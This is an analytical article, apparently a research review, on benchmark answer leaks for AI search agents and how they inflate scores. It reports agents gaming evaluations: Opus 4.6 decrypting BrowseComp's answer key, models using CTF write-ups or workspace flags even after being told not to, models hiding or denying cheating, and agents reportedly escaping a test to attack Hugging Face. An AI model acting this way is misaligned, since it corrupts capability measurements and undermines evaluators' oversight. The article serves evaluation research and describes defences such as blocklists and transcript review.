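The simplest way to estimate the effect on scores is to compare the leaked questions with the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 percentage points higher on the leaked questions, and Sonar Deep Research about 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every leaked question correctly, but they did so well on the others that the gain was only about 7 points. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the leaked questions, and sometimes slightly worse.

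This comparison is weak because the two groups contain different questions. If agents find copies more often when they are struggling, the leaked questions will be harder than average, and the comparison will understate the benefit. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and had the agents answer the leaked questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. The rerun also showed a benefit for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that did not appear in the first comparison. The estimate is still rough because each agent had only 80 to 86 leaked questions on Humanity's Last Exam, so a 15-point fall there means about 12 or 13 answers.

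### From leaked questions to the whole score

The effect on the overall score depends on how many questions leak and how much each leak helps:

inflation = r × (a₁ − a₀)

Here r is the share of questions with a leak, a₁ is the agent's accuracy on those questions when it can see the leaked answers, and a₀ is its accuracy on them when it can't. For Humanity's Last Exam, r is 3.4 per cent and a₁ − a₀ is about 15 points, so the leaks added about half a point to the overall score. The gain could not have exceeded 3.4 points, even if the agents had got every leaked question right with the answers and wrong without them.

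Pang and colleagues give percentages for five other agents before and after blocking the leaks. These percentages match whole numbers of BrowseComp questions. Those for Agents-A1, for example, correspond to 142 leaked questions out of 1,266, with 130 of the 142 answered correctly when the leaks were open and 66 when they were blocked.

| Agent | Questions with a leak | Accuracy on them, leaks open | Accuracy on them, leaks blocked | Rate × effect (points) | Reported fall in overall score (points) |
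|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The last two columns agree so closely that the researchers probably changed only the results for the affected questions. If so, the table illustrates the formula but doesn't test it independently.

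The table also shows that the leak rate alone does not determine how much leaks raise a score. Apodex-mini found leaks more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but gained much less from them, because it could answer about three quarters of those questions anyway. Agents-A1 had both a high rate and a large benefit per leak, and lost about 5 points, ten times the half-point estimate for the Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam.

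### Limiting the search by site and date

Han and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the benefit of searching came from leaks. With search switched off, Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to about a third of its usual level, and its SimpleQA score fell by more than half. Blocking only Hugging Face lowered both scores much less. GPQA scores hardly changed under any restriction, which suggests that the models could answer most of its questions without searching.

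In another test, the agents could search only Hugging Face. They did much worse than when they could use the rest of the web, even when the researchers limited the web search to older pages. If copies on Hugging Face had been the main reason for the high scores, the agents should have kept most of their advantage.

Those older pages came from the date-cutoff test, which allowed only pages published before the day of each benchmark's release, so none could be a copy of the benchmark. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA stayed well above the level without search, which means the agents were finding plenty of useful material unrelated to the tests. Newer pages had evidently helped too, since scores were lower than with unrestricted search, especially for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam.

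Some of those newer pages were probably copies or discussions of the tests, but others may have been ordinary sources. A new encyclopedia article can explain an old fact better than anything published before it. The cutoff can't separate leaks from ordinary sources, so the fall in scores does not measure the effect of leaks alone.

The filter may also have let newer material through. Perplexity told the researchers that it relies on the dates recorded for each page, so pages without dates can get through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested similar filters on Google and DuckDuckGo in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, they asked each search engine for pages from before the question opened. At least one page revealed the outcome for 41 per cent of the questions on Google and 55 per cent on DuckDuckGo.

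In one case, Google returned a missile-tracking page first published in 2017 that its owners kept updating until 2023. In another, a 2016 article's list of related stories included a headline from December 2023. A filter that fails in these ways makes the date-cutoff scores too high, so newer pages could have contributed more than they appeared to. But the failure rates probably don't apply to copies of a benchmark, because news sites constantly add to old pages about wars and missile launches, while a benchmark copy normally appears on a new page with its own date.

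### Three grades of leak

Wang and colleagues object that matching addresses cannot show what an agent learned. They distinguish three grades of leak, which the invented lighthouse question can illustrate.

A metadata leak occurs when the search results include an address that points to a benchmark or to a site that often hosts test material. The agent might see a link containing "browsecomp" and never open it. A question-context leak occurs when the agent retrieves the question's wording, or a very specific part of its background, without the answer. It might find an unanswered forum post asking for help with the lighthouse question. An explicit answer leak occurs when the agent retrieves the question and the correct answer together, as it would from the blogger's post naming Ilse Varnholt.

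The researchers looked for these leaks in six medical and scientific tests with 6,803 questions in total. MedQA comes from the US medical licensing examination, and MedMCQA from entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training in India. The others were the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test; MedXpertQA, a specialist test with ten options per question; Medbullets, a set of practice questions; and 149 carefully checked biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers left out the shorter half of the questions in MMLU and MedMCQA because many of those only require remembering a fact.

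Most of the work used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Several of the researchers are affiliated with Alibaba. Running the agent for the whole study cost only $384, and its transcripts are complete. The table counts the questions for which the agent found an explicit answer at least once.

| Test | Questions | With an explicit answer leak | Score, search off | Score, search on |
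|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.00% | 91.28% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 91.96% | 94.86% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.47% | 87.34% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.45% | 40.61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.44% | 24.83% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.15% | 76.17% |

The agent found explicit answers to about a quarter of MedMCQA's questions, an unusually large share. One likely reason is that it searched for longer on this test, averaging 16 turns per question compared with fewer than 7 on MedQA.

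Metadata leaks were much more common than explicit ones. On MedXpertQA, 40 per cent of the questions had a metadata leak but no more serious leak. However, the researchers' list of suspicious addresses includes all of GitHub and any address containing the word "quiz" or "test", so many of these hits were probably harmless.

Finding a question's wording made the agent more likely to find the answer later. Wang and colleagues estimated that, on five of the tests, a question-context leak multiplied the chance of an explicit leak on each later turn by between about two and nearly seven. The lowest estimate, for Humanity's Last Exam, rested on too few cases to be reliable. An agent that has found a forum post with its exact question is already on the kind of site where someone may have posted the answer.

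### What happens after the agent sees an answer

To measure the immediate effect of a leak, Wang and colleagues compared the agent's provisional answer on the turn when the leak occurred with its answer one turn later. On MedQA, accuracy rose from 7.69 per cent to 89.74 per cent, or from 3 correct answers to 35 out of 39 leaks. (An agent can find the answer to one question more than once.)

| Test | Explicit leaks | Correct at the leak | Correct one turn later | Hazard ratio |
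|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 39 | 7.69% | 89.74% | 4.21 |
| MMLU, medical | 56 | 17.86% | 82.14% | 2.21 |
| MedMCQA | 769 | 19.25% | 79.45% | 2.27 |
| MedXpertQA | 25 | 8% | 48% | 2.49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 5 | 20% | 100% | 8.92 |
| Medbullets | 10 | 0% | 80% | 2.20 |

These jumps exaggerate how much the agent needed the leaks. The researchers counted a turn as wrong if the agent had not yet given an answer, which is common in the middle of a search. The agent scored 89 per cent on MedQA with search switched off, so it would probably have answered most of the leaked questions correctly in the end. Its accuracy on MedQA also appeared to fall after metadata leaks, from 48 to 31 per cent. Seeing an address in a list is unlikely to make an agent less able to answer a question, so the fall more likely reflects how often it gave an answer.

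The agent answered 33 of the 34 leaked MedQA questions correctly, or 97 per cent, compared with about 91 per cent of the rest. Multiplying this 6-point difference by the leak rate of 2.7 per cent gives an estimated effect of less than 0.2 points on the overall score.

When the agent copied a multiple-choice answer from a website, it sometimes gave the wrong letter and corrected it a turn or two later. Some websites list the options in a different order from the test, so the letter marked correct on the page may stand for a different option.

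The hazard ratio in the last column comes from survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long it takes for something to happen to a patient. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer, and time is counted in turns. The model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

The hazard h(t) is the chance that the agent reaches a correct answer on turn t if it has not done so already. The baseline h₀(t) is that chance when no leak has occurred. Each x stands for one grade of leak and changes from 0 to 1 once a leak of that grade has occurred. The matching β measures the effect of that grade, and exp(β) is its hazard ratio.

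Suppose an agent that has seen no leak has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the correct answer on its next turn. An explicit leak raises this to about 2 per cent at the lowest hazard ratio in the table, 2.2, and to about 9 per cent at the highest, 8.9. The increase applies on every later turn too, so the difference builds up quickly.

The highest ratio is also the least certain. It rests on five leaks, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 32. For Medbullets, the interval just includes 1, which would mean no effect. The results for the other four tests are much more certain, and all show that explicit leaks lead agents to correct answers sooner. But a faster answer does not necessarily mean a higher score, because an agent that copies the answer on turn 4 might otherwise have solved the question on turn 12 and received the same mark.

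Metadata leaks were associated with slower progress on five of the six tests, where their hazard ratios were below 1. This is probably because an agent having trouble with a question searches more and sees more web addresses of every kind. The results for question-context leaks were mixed. On MedMCQA, the agent answered 62 per cent of questions correctly when it found the question's wording but no answer, compared with 87 per cent overall.

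### A high leak rate on an easy test

Wang and colleagues also gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial agents. For 60 of the questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99 per cent with search and 97 per cent without.

Leaks on 60 per cent of the questions could have added at most 2 points, because searching added only 2 points in total. An agent that can correctly answer 97 per cent of the questions without searching has almost nothing to gain from finding the answers online. Step Deep Research, from a Chinese developer, had a leak rate of 9 per cent, and its score rose by 1 point with search on.

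The 97 per cent may not measure medical knowledge alone either. MedQA dates from 2020, and the pages the agent opened during the test had probably been on the web long enough for a developer to collect them as training data. Comparing scores with search on and off can't detect answers the model has already memorised.

The third agent, Valyu, found no leaked answers on MedQA, perhaps because it searches selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. The researchers then tried it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, a test made from articles in that database. They found leaks for most of these questions, though the paper gives the number as 65 in one place and 78 per cent in another.

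Whether these should count as leaks is debatable. Each PubMedQA item is a research question, and its answer comes from the abstract of the article that studied it. An agent that finds the abstract has found the original research, much as an agent that finds Varnholt's obituary has found a genuine source. Finding the right article is part of the task if the test is meant to measure medical research, but letting the agent search PubMed adds little of interest if the test is meant to measure reasoning from an abstract it has been given.

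### The "up to 4%" estimate

Wang and colleagues report in their paper's summary that search-time contamination inflated scores by "up to 4%", and in the text they trace this to the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The figure matches the 4.05-point difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.83 per cent) and its score on the 77 questions with no leak of any grade (20.78 per cent).

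This difference measures inflation only if the questions with and without leaks are equally difficult. The researchers say they assume this, but their other results make it doubtful. On MedMCQA, the test where the agent found the most answers, it scored 87.34 per cent overall and 90.24 per cent on the questions without leaks. The same subtraction would mean that leaks lowered its score by almost 3 points. The result for MedQA is also negative. It is more likely that the questions with leaks were harder on these two tests.

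The details of the Humanity's Last Exam result support the same conclusion. The agent answered 37 of the 149 questions correctly, six more than the roughly 31 expected at the 20.78 per cent rate. More than four of the six extra correct answers come from the 66 questions with only a metadata leak, where an address on the suspicious list appeared in the search results but the agent found neither the question nor the answer. It got all three of the questions with explicit answers right, compared with fewer than one expected at the lower rate. It failed the three questions for which it found only the wording.

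Explicit leaks therefore account for between two and three extra answers, or about 1.6 points. The most they could have added is 3 out of 149, or 2.0 points, though this limit could be slightly too low because the researchers' detector missed about one in six explicit leaks when they checked it by hand on Medbullets. The rest of the 4 points could easily be chance. Even if leaks made no difference, groups of 77 and 72 questions would differ by as much as these did about a quarter of the time.

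Leaks probably inflated the MedMCQA score more than any other in the study. The agent correctly answered about 95 per cent of the questions with explicit leaks and about 85 per cent of the others. Multiplying that difference by the leak rate of 24.3 per cent gives an inflation of roughly 2.5 points. Using the agent's 72 per cent score without search as the baseline instead gives about 5.4 points, but this is probably too high, since searching would have helped with some of those questions even without the leaks. To get a reliable figure, the researchers would need to rerun the same questions with the leaks blocked, as Han and colleagues did.

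### When a small leak matters

A leak that adds half a point accounts for little of a large gain. Wang and colleagues mention that web access raised the score of xAI's Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam from 25.4 to 38.6 per cent. Nobody has published its leak rate, but if it was the same 3.4 per cent as for the Perplexity agents, leaks could explain at most about a quarter of that improvement, and probably much less. Other choices in the harness can also affect scores more than leaks do. Pang and colleagues' own agent scored 54.5 per cent on BrowseComp at its first attempt, and 61.6 per cent when they let it start again up to four times after running out of turns, a gain of 7.1 points that is larger than any effect of leaks in their results.

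Rankings change more easily when scores are close. Han and colleagues note that a change of 1 per cent can alter the order on Humanity's Last Exam. In June 2026, a table from R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 64.7 per cent with tools and Mythos 5 at 64.5 per cent, a difference of about five questions out of 2,500. At one point in 2026, the top three entries on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* scored 55.5, 54.9 and 54.4 per cent, and the second and third were the same model at different settings.

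Even without leaks, differences this small would not be strong evidence that one model was better, because a score of about 65 per cent on 2,500 questions has a standard error of about one point. Using more questions reduces this error, but not the error that leaks add when an agent finds 3 per cent of the answers online.

Leaks change the order of systems only if one gains more from them than another. The three Perplexity agents had almost the same leak rate on Humanity's Last Exam, so comparisons among them were less affected than comparisons with agents from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which almost never opened Hugging Face pages at the time. Pang and colleagues report one case in which blocking the leaks changed the order. Agents-A1 scored 63.4 per cent with the leaks open and 58.3 per cent with them blocked, while their own agent scored 61.6 per cent both times. They had an interest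 in that result and give no leak rate for their own agent, but the 5-point fall for Agents-A1 is large enough to take seriously. The other four agents kept their order.

An agent can gain more from each leak when the questions are harder. If it would otherwise answer 25 per cent of the leaked questions correctly, a leak rate of 3.4 per cent can add up to 2.6 percentage points to its score. If it would otherwise answer 97 per cent correctly, a leak rate of 60 per cent can add only 1.8 points.

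The same applies to the hardest questions within a test, which are often the only ones that still separate the best systems. The R&D World table scores Mythos 5 at 93.3 per cent on BrowseComp when run as a team of agents, which leaves about 85 questions unanswered or wrong. Anthropic flagged 11 leaked answers in each of its earlier team runs with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Eleven questions are less than 1 per cent of the test, but they would be about an eighth of those Mythos 5 missed.

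## Agents that go looking for the answers

An agent gets the same score for a leaked answer whether it found the answer by accident or searched for hours. How it got the answer matters more when people judge the model, and four behaviors are easy to confuse: coming across an answer by accident, suspecting a test, searching for the test, and using what turns up. In the BrowseComp case, Opus 4.6 suspected a test, searched for it, and used what it found, all within a single run. Other agents have stopped partway, or used an answer without looking for one.

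### Meeting, suspecting, searching and using

An agent can see an answer without searching for it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that a ready-made agent for TAU-bench, a test of customer service, had real test examples in its instructions. Any model run with those instructions saw benchmark material before its first action, so the researchers discarded the results.

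An agent that finds an answer may not use it. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined runs from a machine-learning benchmark in which the agent opened a file of held-out data but did not use it in the work it submitted.

A model can also suspect that it is being tested without going looking for the test. In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus by hiding a sentence about pizza toppings in a large set of unrelated documents and asking a question about it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the model found the sentence and seemed to suspect it was being evaluated. It already had the answer, so it had no reason to look for the test.

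In its 16 failed attempts, Opus 4.6 searched for the answers but did not use them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list a similar case in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, in which OpenAI's o3 tried to find a leaked solution during tests by the evaluation group METR and failed. Failed searches cannot be detected from the score.

Finally, an agent can use an answer without suspecting a test or searching for one. The medical agent that Wang and colleagues studied copied answers from web pages its searches returned, which it could do without considering why someone had asked the question.

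### Datasets and write-ups

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They then had a language model look for shortcuts in 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of multi-step web tasks, they found that agents got the reference answer from the dataset on Hugging Face or from a research paper in eight cases. Their introduction uses theephrase "many agents" for those who take such shortcuts, which is strong wording for eight cases.

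Agents can find more answers online when they take security tests. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 challenges from past "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a practice system to recover a secret string, the flag, and often publish write-ups afterwards. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (November 2025), Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards agency NIST. They found that GPT-5 had used online flags or walkthroughs to solve Cybench challenges in three runs, and o3 in one. These runs made up 0.3 per cent of the Cybench logs, a figure the centre treats as a lower bound.

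CAISI also found leaks that required no web search. A configuration file for one Cybench task accidentally contained the solution, and agents found it. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the agents had internet access so they could install software. Twice, o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. Failed attempts at shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly.

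In April 2026 Stein, Brown and colleagues published the Meerkat study, which looked for cheating on several agent benchmarks. It found that 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4 per cent), from four models, had relied on public write-ups or overwritten tests. These figures come from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026), which also reported a much higher rate from its own research.

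### A higher count, and a wider definition

Kouremetis and colleagues, at the security company dreadnode, gave 22 models the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. Each model attempted each challenge three times, once with no rule about cheating and once under each of two rules. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked all 1,518 transcripts, and a person settled the remaining disputes.

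The researchers count an agent as cheating on the web if it looks for a write-up, a published solution or the flag itself, and as cheating on the infrastructure if it reads flags or scoring files in its own workspace. Reading about a general technique is allowed. A search for a write-up counts as cheating even if it returns nothing, and even in the runs with no rule, where models were free to use every tool they had.

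With no rule, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and on average the models cheated on 33 per cent of tasks. The table shows results for 12 of the models. The three middle columns give the share of the 23 tasks on which a model tried to cheat, whether or not it then passed. The last two columns give the number of tasks it passed and, in brackets, how many of those involved cheating.

| Model | No rule | Standard rule | Severe rule | Passes, no rule | Passes, severe rule |
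|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0% | 19 (11) | 14 (0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% | 10 (8) | 8 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.5% | 17.4% | 0% | 9 (6) | 10 (0) |
| Grok 4.20 | 52.2% | no valid run | 43.5% | 5 (3) | 4 (3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% | 34.8% | 26.1% | 3 (1) | 2 (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 4.3% | 20 (5) | 18 (1) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4% | 69.6% | 0% | 9 (2) | 9 (0) |
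| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 19 (4) | 16 (0) |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 21.7% | 17.4% | 0% | 8 (2) | 7 (0) |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% | 2 (0) | 3 (2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 10 (1) | 9 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 (0) | 1 (0) |

Despite the paper's title, DeepSeek-R1-0528 never cheated, though it also solved almost nothing. The researchers found no general link between a model's ability and how often it cheated.

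With no rule, 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating, or 37.1 per cent. The paper compares this with CAISI's 0.3 per cent and Meerkat's 3.4 per cent, but CAISI counted successful cheating as a share of all runs, including failures. On that basis the new figure would be 78 out of 506, or about 15 per cent, which is still much higher than CAISI's. Newer models, dedicated search tools and the wider definition probably all contributed to the remaining difference, and the earlier tests may have included instructions that discouraged cheating.

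The effect on scores is smaller than the paper suggests. The average pass rate with no rule was 41.5 per cent, and the average rate of passes without cheating was 26.1 per cent. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating, which assumes that a model that looked for a write-up could not have solved the task honestly. Opus 4.8 often could have, since it passed 19 tasks with no rule, cheating on 11 of them, and passed 20 without cheating under the standard rule to work honestly.

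Comparing the same tasks with and without a rule gives a better estimate. The 22 models passed 210 times with no rule and 185 times under the severe rule, and 11 of those 185 passes still involved cheating. This suggests that cheating inflated the pass rate by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. The whole drop came from five tasks that no model had solved honestly without a rule. Passes on those five fell from 40 to 15, while passes on the other 18 stayed at 170. The grouping was based on the results, so it may exaggerate the pattern, but it makes sense that a published solution helps most with tasks a model cannot do.

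### What a rule changes

The standard rule told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, without reading the flag from the test's own files or searching the internet for the flag or solution. The severe rule warned that evaluators were monitoring the run, listed the prohibited actions, and threatened automatic failure even for a correct flag. Average cheating fell from 33.0 per cent of tasks to 18.6 per cent under the standard rule and 8.5 per cent under the severe one. The share of tasks that models solved honestly rose from 26.1 per cent to 36.0 per cent under the standard rule and 34.4 per cent under the severe one. Evidently, some models that would otherwise have looked up a solution found their own.

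Each model attempted each task only once under each rule. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four tasks out of 23, so many of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Even Gemini 3 Flash's increase under the standard rule, from 7 tasks to 16, is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The drop for Opus 4.8, from 15 tasks to 2 and then to none, is much too large to dismiss as chance.

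The rules worked better against web searches than against searching the workspace. The number of tasks with web cheating fell from 161 with no rule to 25 with the severe rule, but the number with infrastructure cheating rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never searched their workspace for answers began to do so under the severe rule, even though it also prohibited that.

In eight runs, a model referred to the rule and then broke it. Qwen 3.6 Plus spent about 145 messages on an honest attempt at one challenge before it searched for the challenge by name and found a write-up. It wrote that it should not read the page and went back to work. About 80 messages later, still without a solution, it searched again, opened a write-up and used it to get the flag.

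The effect of instructions has varied widely in other studies. ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, stricter wording on this benchmark reduced cheating from more than 85 per cent to as little as 1 per cent, while a rule in the CTFusion study lowered the pass rate by a relative 29 per cent. Hamin and Edelman recommend putting clear rules in task prompts, partly to make comparisons fairer. Without them, a model that guesses what the evaluator wants and holds back can score lower than one that doesn't hold back.

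### Was Opus 4.6 at fault?

Anthropic did not classify the BrowseComp decryptions as a security problem, because nobody had restricted the model's search. The Decoder reports that the company did acknowledge a concern about how far a model might go to finish a task, especially in long and expensive runs.

Anthropic's view is easy to defend if the model is judged by its instructions, because it used the tools it had been given to read public files. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes a July 2026 case in which limits did exist. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test and attacked Hugging Face, though METR and Redwood Research found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scorer.

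The lack of a rule against looking for the answer key is a weak excuse for what Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp, because its behavior on Cybench gives little reason to expect that a polite request would have stopped it. On Cybench, it tried to cheat on 7 of the 23 tasks with no rule and on 7 with the standard rule, and five of its passes involved cheating each time. Only the severe rule reduced the number of tasks on which it tried to cheat, to one. However, this is a small sample from a different kind of test.

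A stricter standard is whether the agent did what the person asking plainly wanted. Someone who asks an agent to name a lighthouse keeper usually wants the right name. But Opus 4.6 suspected that its question came from a benchmark, and the people who run a benchmark on web research want the agent to do the research. In the model's defence, this was only a guess, and its first guess about which benchmark had been wrong. However, to take the answer from the decrypted file, it had to find its own question there, which removed most of the doubt before it replied. By this standard the model was at fault, though not gravely, since it harmed nobody and Anthropic could see what it had done.

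Hamin and Edelman define cheating without reference to the model's intentions. They argue in NIST's *Background* to their study that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. They treat a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate and important issue. The two decrypted answers were therefore invalid as evidence of research ability, even if the model did nothing wrong.

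Disclosure is a third standard. An agent that says "I found this name in a benchmark's answer key" lets the reader decide how much weight to give the answer. Opus 4.6 wrote openly about its suspicions during the run, but The Decoder does not report whether the model's final answers mentioned the key, so it is unclear whether they met this standard. A user who saw only the final answer would have known about the key only if the answer mentioned it.

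In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five other models in security tests with defined limits. All five tried to cheat, which AISI defines as breaking a rule or going outside the scope of the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they did not reliably admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some may have misunderstood the limits.

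A defender of Opus 4.6 could reply that a research agent is supposed to find answers by any means open to it. People at work often look up existing solutions, and an employer would rather have a correct answer today than wait a week for an original one. If a question asks for the name of a lighthouse keeper and a blog post already gives it, an agent that ignores the post and spends another million tokens on harbour records is wasting its user's money. The agent also can't easily tell which pages a tester would prefer it not to read.

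This is a good defence of the conduct when nobody has set a rule, but it doesn't make the score more useful. People use a BrowseComp result to predict how an agent will handle questions that nobody has answered yet, which have no answer key. The strategy can also serve a user badly, as in the four runs that ended without a usable answer.

As with PubMedQA, whether an open route is legitimate depends on what the test measures. Shao and colleagues audited 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, a set of scientific problems meant to test independent reasoning. They judged 331 of the scores (67 per cent) misleading, mostly because the agents had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution, which an agent can do without breaking any rule. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.85 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.40.

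### Suspicion that a model does not voice

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably taking a test. The BrowseComp case is a clear example. Opus 4.6 suspected a test because the question was oddly specific and it had not found the answer. It wrote down this suspicion and then acted on it.

The model first mentioned a benchmark after hundreds of failed searches, but this doesn't show when it began to suspect one. It may have noticed the odd wording much earlier and had no reason to bring it up while ordinary searching still looked promising. The figure of 18 runs also doesn't measure how often the model suspected a test, since it leaves out any run in which the model suspected one but carried on with the research.

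Agents do not always fail for a long time before looking for the answers, either. In the Cybench study, Opus 4.8 identified one challenge as a known competition problem after fewer than 40 messages and went straight to the official solutions. Kouremetis and colleagues found no strong pattern in when cheating began.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations, which Anthropic has used to try to detect a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the explanations showed signs of this suspicion 16 per cent of the time, although Claude never voiced it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites further rates from this work of about 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified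 and less than 1 per cent in real conversations whose users had opted in.

The low rate in real conversations suggests that the method does not find suspicion everywhere, although conversations differ from coding tasks in many other ways. None of these rates comes from BrowseComp, but they make it risky to assume that a model didn't suspect a test just because its transcript doesn't mention one.

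Written reasoning can similarly fail to reveal cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 per cent of the actions that the UK institute classed as cheating, because the model itself determines when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40 per cent of cases.

Suspicion matters most if it changes what a model does. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the change as

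ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often a model behaves in a certain way under test-like conditions, and P_D is how often it does so in ordinary use. Averaging the two can hide the difference. A model that always does something in tests and never in use has the same average, over an equal mix, as a model that does it half the time in both.

P_D has no obvious value for decrypting an answer key, because ordinary questions do not come with one. Vishwarupe and colleagues call a claim undetermined when the task exists only as a test. The BrowseComp runs therefore cannot show whether Opus 4.6 behaves differently with real users.

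They also differ from the case that worries safety researchers most, in which a model suspects a safety test and behaves better than it otherwise would, which could make it look more trustworthy than it is. On BrowseComp, suspicion led the model to a shortcut that raised a capability score. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be well aligned, with about as little misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

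## Blocking web addresses and reading transcripts

A model told not to look for the answers can still do so, so evaluators can use a blocklist, which makes the search and fetch tools refuse certain addresses. Nobody can list every copy of a test in advance, but evaluators can also read the transcripts afterwards and correct the score. Anthropic did both when it tested Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, and the model's system card gives the procedure and the full blocklist.

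### Anthropic's procedure

When tested with tools, Opus 4.6 could search the web, open pages and run code, using up to three million tokens. Anthropic applied the blocklist to both the search tool and the fetch tool. Both need blocking because search snippets can reveal answers, and the agent can open an address it remembers from training or finds on another page without searching for it. Neither block affects a code tool with its own internet connection, so testers have to block that connection separately.

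After the runs, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reviewed every transcript and flagged those in which the agent seemed to have taken an answer from a page about the test. People at Anthropic then read the flagged transcripts and marked the answer wrong in each confirmed case.

People therefore check only what the model flags. They can dismiss false alarms, but any leak the model misses still affects the score. On 17 February 2026 Anthropic lowered the score with tools from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent because an improved detection process had found three cases the original had missed. Three questions out of 2,500 make little difference, but the correction shows that a single review of every transcript can miss leaks.

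Anthropic has kept the procedure for later models. A summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the same steps for Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published in April. Opus 4.6, which had decrypted BrowseComp's answers, had taken over reviewing the transcripts for leaks. According to a comment on a web forum, Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still ends with a blocklist for this test.

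### The matching rule

The Opus 4.6 list has 27 patterns. Ten cover whole sites, such as Hugging Face and the test's website. Two cover any address containing `last-exam` or `hle-exam`. The other 15 cover single pages, including the paper that introduced the test, a Hacker News discussion and a post on X.

To check an address, the software removes every forward slash from both the address and the pattern and changes all capitals to lower case. If the address then contains the pattern, the tool blocks the page.

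The pattern `scale.com` would block the website of Scale AI, where Han and colleagues work, but also upscale.com, an unrelated domain. Anthropic instead included the `://` that comes before the domain in a full address, which leaves `:scale.com` once the slashes are removed. This doesn't match upscale.com, which has a "p" before "scale". A separate pattern, `.scale.com`, covers the company's subdomains. The table applies the rule to some invented pages.

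| Page | Address without slashes | Pattern found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's blog | `https:scale.comblog` | `:scale.com` | Refused |
| A Scale AI subdomain | `https:labs.scale.comtests` | `.scale.com` | Refused |
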